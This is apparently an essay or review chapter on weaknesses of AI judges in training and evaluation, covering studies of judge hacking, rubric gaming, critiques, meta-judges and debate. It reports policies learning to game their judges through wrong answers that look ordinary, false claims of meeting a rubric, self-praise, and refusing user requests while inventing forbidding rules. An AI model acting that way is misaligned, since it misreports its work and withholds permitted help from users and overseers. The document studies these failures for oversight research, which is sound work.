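A policy can also exploit a judge with wrong answers that look ordinary. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The judges saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and replied only yes or no. The table shows results for the smaller policy on 200 test problems, before training and after 150 steps.

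| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

One accepted solution to a problem about drawings was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. It contained no flattery, false authority or hidden instruction.

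The judges did not change during training. They made more mistakes because the policy had shifted towards giving wrong answers that they accept. Error rates measured before training therefore become outdated as training proceeds.

As a control, Wang trained the same policies on the true answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges were probably the reason it hadn't improved when trained on their verdicts. The smaller policy didn't detectably improve even with true answers, so flat accuracy under a judge proves little in its case. But its accuracy didn't collapse with true answers either, so the weak judges probably caused the fall to 9%.

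Wang asked whether the pace of exploitation depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy or on the judge itself. The 0.5B policy fooled the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy fooled the 7B judge, the opposite of what should happen if a wide gap protects the judge. A second comparison also pointed to the judge itself, but 12 pairings of policy and judge were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

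The evidence on how far exploitation goes is better. Wang measured it as the fooled fraction:

*h* = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FPR₀ is that share before training. The fraction is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before, and 1 if it accepts them all. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to end with lower fractions (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone did not keep the fraction low, since three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the smaller policy.

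In nearly all of these pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied a judge weaker than the policy and, by Wang's account, found that the policy exploited an even weaker judge faster. Having one model criticise each solution and another reply before the judge decided reduced the exploitation.

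### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons in writing is harder to exploit. They used general user requests, where nobody can look up the right answer. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave only a score, while others learned from the large model's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three small policies against each judge.

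As usual, most of the policies trained against score-only judges eventually got a perfect 9 from their own judge while the gold standard's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With the reasoning judges, the gold standard's scores rose too, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that this apparent success was not real. In more than 100 responses they inspected from one Llama 3.1 8B policy, the model consistently refused the user's request, invented a rule that forbade it, and praised the refusal. One of these requests was for 350 words on habits worth changing. The gold-standard judge was still misled by these responses after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target them.

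The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 and behind only o3 among the models listed. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained on a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

I don't think these results show that reasoning makes a judge robust. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without giving them the gold standard's reasoning to copy, and policies exploited those judges in the usual way. Yet in an ordinary test, the two kinds of 4B judge agreed with the gold standard about equally well (85.1 and 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Copying the reasoning may have mattered because it left the small judge open to being fooled by the same text as the larger gold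 standard. If so, reasoning made the exploitation harder to detect, because the gold standard was meant to catch it and was fooled too.

The pairwise experiment also gives some evidence of damage to the judge's reasoning. The policy's responses restated the task with extra requirements that they met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own. This frame inheritance can lead a judge to fault the rival response for ignoring requirements the user never set. Liu and colleagues give an example of such a judgment but don't report how often it happened.

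### Claims of having met the rubric

When developers train a policy with a rubric, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of available points the response earns. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found that a policy can learn to get points for criteria it hasn't met.

Small Qwen2.5 models first learned to imitate answers to science questions written by a larger model, which was given the rubric and told to maximise its score. They then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3 32B as the judge. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, the trained policy replied that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A differently trained policy that wrote out actual formulas got 0.65.

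The researchers searched for responses with such claims and had the same judge regrade them, this time quoting supporting text for each content criterion and giving no credit for claims alone. Software then removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. Responses without such claims kept their original scores.

| Training | Share regraded | Average score before | Average score after |
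|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 75% | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| The same, without the instruction to maximise the score | 43% | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

In the second row, the policy had learned a different trick: it wrote outlines that told the reader to explain a point or give an example, and the judge gave credit as if the explanation were there. The search here looked for lists of such instructions. The third row shows the researchers' own method, in which the policy learns from a larger model's word-by-word predictions on text the policy wrote.

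When the judge graded the responses again, the average fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking the quotations lowered it only slightly further, to 0.40. The judge could evidently notice the missing content when it had to look for it, so it had probably been too lenient before. But the stricter prompt may also have led it to reject some good work. The third row can't rule that out, because more than 98% of those responses kept their old scores automatically.

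The original judge returned only true or false for each criterion, so we can't tell whether it would have invented a derivation to justify its marks, as Deng and colleagues' grader did with a student's answer, or reported that there was none.

By this point in training, all eight responses got full marks in 41.2% of the groups. When every score is 1, the group's average is also 1, so every response has an advantage of zero. Suppose seven responses only claim to contain the derivation and one actually does. The rubric reward doesn't favor the real one, so it can't correct the policy's habit of claiming to include a derivation that is missing. A length penalty could still separate the responses, but by their length rather than by whether they answer the question.

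More detailed scores can break some of these ties. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), judges rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, and the share of groups with identical rewards fell in seven of eight settings. More detailed scores won't help if the judge gives all eight responses a 10.

Policies trained on other judges have learned to praise themselves too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, sycophancy and verbosity as typical exploits. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a creative-writing policy trained on a scalar reward model added passages of self-justification and praise about seven times as long as those from a policy trained on a generative reward model. The two policies also used different training algorithms, so the type of judge may not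 explain the whole difference.

A stronger judge only partly solves the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges gave less undeserved credit, but that the rubric could leave out important faults. Judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the model as it was before training when they didn't. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit by omitting random criteria at each training step. It also warns that exploitation sets in late and can't be detected from scores taken only at the end of a run.

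### When the critique guides a revision

A critique can do similar damage without any training. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe systems in which one model writes a mathematical proof, a grader criticises it, and the first model revises it, often for many rounds. Sometimes the proof settles into what they call a cognitive well, a form that is badly wrong but that the grader accepts.

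Their main example comes from an earlier evaluation of another team's system on 30 olympiad-style problems. On 28 of them, the system produced a proof that its own grader scored 7 out of 7 in five separate calls. A second grader, which had a human solution for comparison, marked most of those proofs as completely wrong.

This can happen even if every criticism is correct. Suppose a proof has ten flaws, and the grader can detect seven of them but never the other three. It lists the seven and rejects the proof. The solver fixes only those seven, and the grader finds no flaws in the revised proof. Its flaw recall has fallen from 70% to zero, although the grader is no worse than before. Grading the proof five times doesn't help, because repetition catches only flaws that the grader misses by chance.

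Dang and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis. They also found that the solver had exploited a logical loophole in that grader's instructions, so the result of 28 out of 30 may reflect one faulty prompt as much as revision in general. Their own system gives the solver only a short list of mistakes, some phrased as questions. It also takes doubtful steps out of the proof and asks fresh copies of the model to prove or disprove them separately. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 87.6% on the same kind of problem, but it differs from its rivals in several other ways, so that score doesn't isolate the effect of shorter feedback or fresh copies.

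A single round of feedback can be useful. Zhang and colleagues had a judge suggest one to three kinds of improvement and then write specific advice for the policy. The revised answers scored higher in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. But the judge had seen the rubric when it chose the improvements, and another model then graded the revisions against a rubric, so some of the gain may have come from advice aimed at what the grader would check.

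### Whether the critique should come before the verdict

Zhang and colleagues also compared judges that write a critique before the verdict, judges that write it after, and judges that give only a verdict. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions using two judges, then had gpt-oss-120b grade the results on four test sets.

Putting the verdict first gave the best average score in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but its advantage over putting the critique first was mostly limited to the weaker judge, Qwen2.5 3B. With that judge, putting the verdict first raised the policies' scores by an average of 1.8 points out of 100. With gpt-oss-20b, the average difference was less than 0.1 points.

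Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write an inaccurate critique and then base a wrong verdict on it. The stronger judge may also be less sensitive to whether the critique or the verdict comes first because it is a reasoning model, which can work through the response before writing either.

In seven of eight settings, the critique also supported the verdict more often when it was written after the verdict. This may not be an improvement, because rationalisation would produce the same result. The auditing model checked whether the critique supported the verdict, not whether the critique was true or named the flaws that mattered.

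Judges that gave the verdict first were also more lenient. They recognised more of the criteria that a response had met, but also credited more that it had not met. A policy can exploit those false credits in training, so giving the verdict first could be riskier over a long run even if it gives better results in a short one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this or add manipulative content.

Earlier results don't show which order is better either. Writing first reduced drift in *Faithful or Fabricated?* but tended to increase score inflation in Hwang and colleagues' side experiment. The better order probably depends on the judge and on how the critique will be used. A team that trains on the score alone can choose whichever order gives the better policy, but a team that uses the critique for revision needs to check that what it says is true.

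### Rewarding the critique itself

A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts may almost stop explaining them. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a moderation model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 when it was trained this way, and some became almost meaningless. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques.

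One remedy is to reward the judge's critique as well as its verdict. In that comparison, the judge earned one point for the right verdict, plus a bonus if its main criticisms matched those of a human. A wrong verdict earned nothing, however good the critique. Another model decided whether the criticisms matched, so the judge was itself being trained on the scores of a second judge, which it could learn to exploit.

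The researchers first measured how well the judge's critique matched the human's by recall, the share of the human's points that the critique included. Recall doesn't penalize extra criticisms, so the judge soon learned to write far too many, and its performance on benchmarks got worse. For example, if the human made two points and the judge makes two, one of which matches, recall is 50%. If the judge instead makes 20 points that include both of the human's, recall is 100%, although the other 18 have no match.

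They therefore switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's points that match:

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge that lists 20 points now scores only 18%, compared with 50% for the one that lists two. But after long training, the paper's judge began to repeat its criticisms. Its responses became extremely long, and the reward for its critiques rose while its verdicts got worse. The paper doesn't explain how repetition raised the reward, but the matching model may have counted each copy as another match. If the judge with two points listed its good point nine times, its apparent precision would rise from 50% to 90% and its F1 score to 64%, which is enough for the bonus because the bonus requires more than 50%. The researchers responded by telling the matching model to check for repetition.

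Rewarding a critique by its results can also fail by making the critic too cautious. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained a model to criticise another model's answers to mathematics problems and rewarded it according to how those answers turned out after revision. The critic encouraged the other model to leave its answers alone. This may have been a safe strategy, because a critique that changes nothing can't spoil a correct answer.

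Rewarding critiques still seems worthwhile. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a judge given a bonus for its critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in them, compared with 1,633 for a judge rewarded only for verdicts. It used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less. Its verdicts improved modestly, with a reported average accuracy across seven benchmarks of 64.8%, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. However, the seven scores the paper lists for the judge with the bonus average 63.4%, not 64.8%.

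The best evidence that the critiques themselves improved comes from a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro used them to rewrite answers, with instructions to change only what the critique called for. On programming problems, 87.2% of the rewritten answers were correct when the critiques came from the judge with the bonus, and 82.3% when they came from the judge without it. Tests determined whether the programs were correct, so this gain didn't depend on persuading another judge.

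## Why automated evaluations cannot be audited by reading the judge's explanations alone

An automated evaluation runs a model on a set of tasks and has software or an AI judge grade the results. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. The record of a single run, called a transcript or trajectory, can fill dozens of pages. The UK's AI Security Institute analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from recent tests. Few teams can read that much, so they may read the judge's explanations instead.

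The judge's explanation and score come from the same reading of the run. If the judge wrongly believes that the agent saved a file, its explanation will probably repeat the error.

### How evaluation teams use explanations

Some teams check a judge's scores by reading its explanations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to compare a judge's outputs with human judgments on a representative sample, keep logs of the judge's work, and read transcripts, particularly of failed runs and odd outputs. But a team could follow the sampling advice by comparing only the scores. A team that concentrates on failed runs and odd outputs could also miss a run that the judge wrongly passed, because it may look neither failed nor odd.

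Explanations also help teams find out why a model fails. For *OmniStepBench*, a benchmark for agents, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model sort 333 failed runs by cause and give its reasons, then checked the sorting by hand. The most common cause, at 27%, was failing to finish in time or to deliver the required file. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) uses three models to look for cheating in transcripts. Each model gives a confidence score, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, which a person can look up.

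Developers may then use these diagnoses to decide what to fix.

### What people found when they checked the critiques

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) measured how often critiques of agents are sound. They ran agents on customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an item from an order, and on data-analysis tasks that required code. Two open-weight models, one at two levels of reasoning effort, judged each step, writing a critique before deciding whether the step contained an error. Three data scientists then labelled all 1,131 critiques from the 225 runs in which a judge had flagged something.

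| Judge | Spot on | Right place, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 250 (58%) | 112 (26%) | 68 (16%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 157 (35%) | 109 (24%) | 187 (41%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 148 (60%) | 68 (27%) | 32 (13%) |
| All | 555 (49%) | 289 (26%) | 287 (25%) |

Only about half of the critiques were sound, even though nobody had tried to manipulate the judges. Scoring only where the judges found errors would have counted 844 flags as correct, but about a third of those came with a wrong or inadequate reason.

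The paper's abstract reports that the strongest judge reached 88% agreement on location and 65% on reasoning, but the published counts don't reproduce those figures. No judge scored higher overall than 87% on location and 60% on spot-on critiques.

The labels may be a little harsh, because the annotators could see the whole run while the judges saw only the steps so far. Some flags may have been reasonable at the time. The annotators agreed well with each other on an initial batch of 15 runs (Krippendorff's α of 0.78), but only one person labelled each of the other runs.

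Counsel also doesn't measure the errors that judges missed, as Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge. Finding them would have meant searching every unflagged step, which is the work the judge was supposed to save. This omission matters when comparing judges. Qwen3 had a slightly higher share of spot-on critiques than GPT-OSS at high effort, but it produced only 148 of them, compared with 250. Someone who read only the critiques might pick Qwen3 as the more reliable judge without noticing how much less it had found.

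If manipulative content made a judge overlook errors, this would be hard to notice from the judge's explanations alone, just as steady accuracy can hide a loss of error detection. The remaining critiques might all be true and might not mention the cue that changed the verdict.

Some researchers plant errors in agent runs to measure what judges miss. *BabelJudge* (2026) starts with a correct agent run and damages it in one of nine ways, such as swapping one tool's name for another or removing a step. *trajectory-judge* (2026) also uses runs whose labels are correct by construction, so any flag on a clean run is a false alarm. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make themselves.

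Some evidence suggests that better critiques help an agent perform better. In a side experiment, Pisupati and colleagues had a judge review each step of a customer-service agent and ask for one retry if it saw a problem. The agent's results improved significantly only when the researchers gave the judge 20 accurate critiques as examples. The effect was small and was the only significant one among six comparisons, so the experiment needs repeating.

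### How a correct total can hide wrong explanations

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 60. The judge also passes 60, but not the same 60. Its explanations of the 40 failures it reports are about as reliable as the critiques in Counsel.

| What the judge did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed a completed task | 50 |
| Passed a task the agent had failed | 10 |
| Failed a task for the right reason | 20 |
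| Failed a task for the wrong reason | 10 |
| Failed a task the agent had completed | 10 |

The reported success rate of 60% is exactly right. A reviewer who spot-checks 12 of the passes should come across about two false ones, but if the explanations describe finished work, the reviewer will approve both unless they open the record.

An engineer who wants to know why the agent fails has 40 explanations to read, and half of them are wrong. Ten real failures are missing because the judge passed them. If most of the wrong explanations blame the search tool when the agent had misread a date, the engineer may spend a week on the search tool and see no improvement.

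### Credit for work the agent never did

The audit in OmniStepBench found real cases of this kind. Liu and colleagues tested 42 models on up to 233 tasks each. In 4,096 runs, an AI judge supplied all or part of the score, based on the task, a rubric, the agent's final files and a summary of the agent's actions. Software then searched for positive scores with little supporting evidence, using signs such as whether the agent had written a file or used a tool.

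This search flagged 182 runs. A second judge from a different company, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed them and decided that the record did not support the score in 143. The researchers reset those scores to zero.

| Why the score was unsupported | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent went round in circles until it ran out of room, without finishing | 86 |
| The judge mistook the answer in the rubric for the agent's answer | 26 |
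| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool command but ran nothing | 20 |
| The agent's output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time but still got credit | 4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that many of these errors arose because the judge mistook plausible text for completed work. In one case, the agent had to find suspicious values in a table and replied that there were none. The judge wrote that the agent had correctly identified two, and gave the place names and figures. It took these from the reference answer, much as Deng and colleagues' grader credited a student with reasoning the student never wrote. The judge's explanation is specific and accurate about the table, so a reader would have to check the agent's reply to discover that it reported no suspicious values.

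In another case, the agent had to answer a question and save the answer in a file. It wrote what looked like a save command containing the right answer, but never created the file. The judge gave it full marks. A score of zero would be fair if the evaluation tests whether agents finish tasks, but less fair if it tests what they know.

The 143 scores with unsupported credit are only 3.5% of the judged runs. But based on the number of judged tasks each model attempted, the judge made this error in about 10% of runs by the 12 models the researchers hosted, compared with 0.7% of runs by the 30 commercial models. The self-hosted models were weaker on average, so the errors made the gap between the two groups look smaller than it was.

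The real number of mistakes is probably higher, because the second judge reviewed only the 182 suspicious runs. The audit could not have caught a run where the agent worked hard and produced a file, but got the answer wrong and the first judge missed the error. It also did not check for scores that were too low.

Human experts scored 100 of the judged runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original scores differed from the experts' scores by 0.098 on average, and the audited scores by 0.049. Correcting a run can reduce its error by at most 1, so as few as five runs could account for the whole improvement.

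Liu and colleagues did not add manipulative content to these runs. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written reasoning can lead a judge to overrate the agent's success even when its actions and their results stay the same.

### Asking a second judge to check the first

The usual remedy for a doubtful critique is to have a second model, called a meta-judge, evaluate it. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes some encouraging results. In one study, Yuran Li and colleagues had models score other judges' evaluations and discarded those with low scores. The remaining evaluations were more often right, with precision more than 15% higher on one benchmark.

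Discarding bad critiques can't supply a criticism the first judge never made. Silva and colleagues also warn that models share biases, so layers of judges mostly check whether an evaluation is consistent rather than whether it is true.

A second judge that is given only the critique can check only whether it is consistent. The explanation about the two suspicious values would pass easily, since it is detailed and supports the score. To catch the mistake, the second judge needs the agent's reply. For longer tasks, it also needs a record of which commands ran and which files exist, which should come from the computer system rather than the agent's own account.

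If the second judge can read the full work, any manipulative content in it can mislead that judge too. Evidence that the agent couldn't have written, such as the final state of a database, is therefore especially valuable.

In OmniStepBench, the second judge received the first judge's score and reasons together with the full record of each run. Preiss and Yang's experiment suggests that a proposed score can influence a reviewer's reasons, so the check would be more independent if the second judge listed the flaws before reading the first judge's list. This could also reveal flaws that the first judge had missed. The second judge may also have done better simply because it had the full record, while the first had only a summary.

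Choosing a model from another company helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about what follows from a short text. The judges made so many of the same mistakes that the panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and it did little or no better than its best member. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*, a panel of *n* judges is worth this many independent votes:

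*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.4, the result is 2.1. The correlation could differ for critiques of agent runs, which the study did not test.

A second judge can also have all the relevant material and still give top marks to most of what it reviews. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini argued for the strengths of school essays and, in a separate role, for their weaknesses. GPT-5-mini read the essay, the rubric, the debater's instructions and the argument, then marked the argument from 1 to 3 on three criteria. It gave the top mark for following instructions in 76.5% of cases, for the quality of the justification in 79.3%, and for grounding in the essay in 93.1%.

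Nobody compared these marks with human ones, so many of them may have been deserved. But a criterion on which 93% of arguments get the top mark does little to separate good arguments from bad ones. The criterion also measured whether the argument cited specific passages, which a debater can do while misreading them. Keramati and colleagues report that the debater defending the essay frequently presented weak or incorrect evidence as strong.

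Suppose an equally generous judge reviewed 100 critiques, of which 50 were sound, about the same share as in Counsel. If it approved 93, at least 43 of those would be unsound, and if it approved 76, at least 26 would be.

### What an evaluation report should state about its judge

A report that relies on an AI judge's explanations should give readers at least the following information:

1. What the judge saw. The report should say whether the judge had the full record, a summary or only the agent's own account, and whether it wrote its explanation before or after the verdict.
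2. How many explanations people checked against the record, and how they chose them. The sample should include passes as well as failures, and the results should show how often a right verdict came with a wrong reason.
3. What share of known errors the judge named, and how often it raised false alarms on clean work.
4. How these results changed when the work contained manipulative content. If nobody tested this, the report should say so.
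5. What any second judge saw, how often it approved the first judge's critiques, and how well its decisions matched those of people.

Good agreement on scores can't replace the second item. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark on cultural errors, cites research by Sachdeva and colleagues that found only moderate agreement between models and people on which passages contain errors. The fifth item is necessary because models that review transcripts also perform unevenly. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide involving the UK and US government institutes, warns that these models' effectiveness varies with context and that they detect explicit signs of cheating better than subtle ones.

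The human check is slow. Counsel's annotators needed about 20 minutes for each customer-service run and 30 for each coding run, so checking all 225 once would take around 80 hours. A smaller check can still be useful, because a team could review 100 explanations chosen at random and estimate the share that are sound to within about 10 percentage points.

Outsiders could do some of the work of checking a judge's explanations against the evaluation logs if they had access to them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that developers release their evaluation logs by default, with restricted access where necessary. A report can still quote explanations that nobody has checked against the logs, but it should not present them as evidence of why a model failed.

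## What happens when weaker judges rely on critiques of stronger models

Scalable oversight is the attempt to have people or weaker models supervise more capable models. Many proposals depend on critiques, because a supervisor may be able to check a flaw that it could not have found. For example, few people would notice that a long program fails when its input is zero, but once a critic says so, anyone who can trace the program with that input can check. Critiques lose this advantage if the supervisor believes or dismisses them without checking.

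### Early tests with people as judges

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries and measured whether its critiques helped people find flaws. Some summaries contained a planted flaw that the writer had tried to make hard to detect. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when they could also read the model's critiques. The writers who planted the flaws considered 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were mostly valid.

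Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models recognised a flawed answer with how well they explained what was wrong with it. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two was smaller in larger models, and concluded that models may detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded each one. The critic caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

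The critic also invented more bugs than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false or trivial complaints. Contractors who edited the critic's output caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. McAleese and colleagues still described the rate of invented and trivial problems as quite high, and warned that an invented bug could lead a person to make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

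In a further test, the critic reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. The critiques were useful, since people who took a second look without one rated such answers as poorly only 6% of the time. But about three in four of the critic's reports did not identify a serious problem, and the reader had to work out which ones did.

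### A weaker model as the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a weaker model as the judge instead of a person. A proposer answers a problem, and a critic running on the same model as the proposer says whether it agrees and why. The two then argue for two rounds. The judge reads the problem, the answer and the arguments, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. The critic is free to agree, so neither side has to defend a position it would reject.

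The researchers compared this debate with three simpler formats. In consultancy, the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. In the second format, the judge sees only the answer, and in the third, it also sees the critic's first statement.

The study used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require the solver to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. Hidden tests and known solutions showed whether each label was right.

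The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". Plain accuracy would overstate how well a lenient judge performs. A judge that accepted every program from the strongest Qwen model would be right about 74% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.42.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (proposer, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) |
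|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in two. Where it helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones changed little. Reducing wrongful acceptances is the more valuable correction if the labels will be used to train a model, because accepting a wrong answer rewards it.

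The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. When Qwen3.5 122B judged the same debates with the original prompt, the gain fell to 3.3 points. Compared with the original setup, the judge in both cases did better without a critic and about the same with one, so the gain depended heavily on how badly the judge did without help.

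The error rates help to explain why the pairings differ.

| Proposer and judge | Critic was wrong | Judge was wrong, seeing only the answer | Judge was wrong, after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 10.7% | 21.7% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1% | 24.2% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 21.9% | 37.0% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 20.3% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
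| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 23.7% | 25.1% | 22.4% |

In the first three pairings, the critic made far fewer mistakes than the judge did alone, and the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic. In the last two, the critic could do little to help the judge. Elasky and colleagues describe the gpt-oss critic and judge as about equally good, but by these counts the critic was wrong more often than the judge.

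Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The three successful pairings also used the more capable models. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits five cases.

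### Four kinds of reasoning behind a verdict

To find out whether the judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' written verdicts and sort the reasoning into four kinds. Suppose a program should sort people by surname but sorts them by first name, and its author explains that it "puts the names in alphabetical order".

| Kind of reasoning | What the judge does | In the example |
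|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does its own work, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample | Tries "Zoe Adams" and "Adam Young" and sees that they come out in the wrong order |
| Shortcut | Relies on what others have said | Repeats that the program puts the names in alphabetical order |
| Frame inheritance | Checks the work against the author's account of the task | Tries several names and confirms that the first names are in alphabetical order |
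| Rationalisation | Builds an argument for a wrong verdict | Argues that sorting by first name is what the task must have meant |

Frame inheritance is the hardest of these to spot because the judge does check something. It was also the main reason judges accepted wrong answers to the puzzles, appearing in 89–100% of those verdicts. In one case, the proposer claimed that the solution was four copies of the input, some flipped, although one of the puzzle's examples contradicts this rule. Opus 4.5 confirmed rows that the proposer had already checked against the rule, and accepted a grid with 165 wrong cells.

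In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected that the input couldn't appear twice in the solution, then dropped the point. The judge tested the objection against all five examples anyway and rejected the grid. The critic was useful here because it gave the judge something to check other than the proposer's rule.

On code, the two pairings that gained nothing failed in a simpler way. When their judges accepted wrong programs, they took shortcuts in 92–100% of the verdicts, most often by restating a claim from the proposer as if they had confirmed it.

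Rationalisation appeared in 67–100% of the verdicts that rejected correct answers. This figure is less informative than it seems, because a judge that gives any reasons for rejecting a correct answer has almost by definition argued for a wrong verdict.

### Less checking behind the same accuracy

The next table covers only verdicts that were right. It shows how often the judge had done its own checking.

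| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

Adding a critic cut gpt-oss 20B's rate of verification from 67% to 16% in one comparison and from 82% to 31% in the other, but its macro-F1 stayed between 0.77 and 0.79 in all four formats.

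This is the most direct evidence so far that a judge's reasoning can get worse while its results stay the same. The judge saw the same problems and answers, and the comparison includes only correct verdicts.

A judge that copies its critic takes on the critic's error rate, so its accuracy may change little if the two have similar error rates. The gpt-oss critic was wrong about 20% of the time and the judge alone about 17%, so copying lowered accuracy only slightly. But the judge had become much more dependent on the critic. A judge that copied a critic with a 40% error rate would also be wrong 40% of the time.

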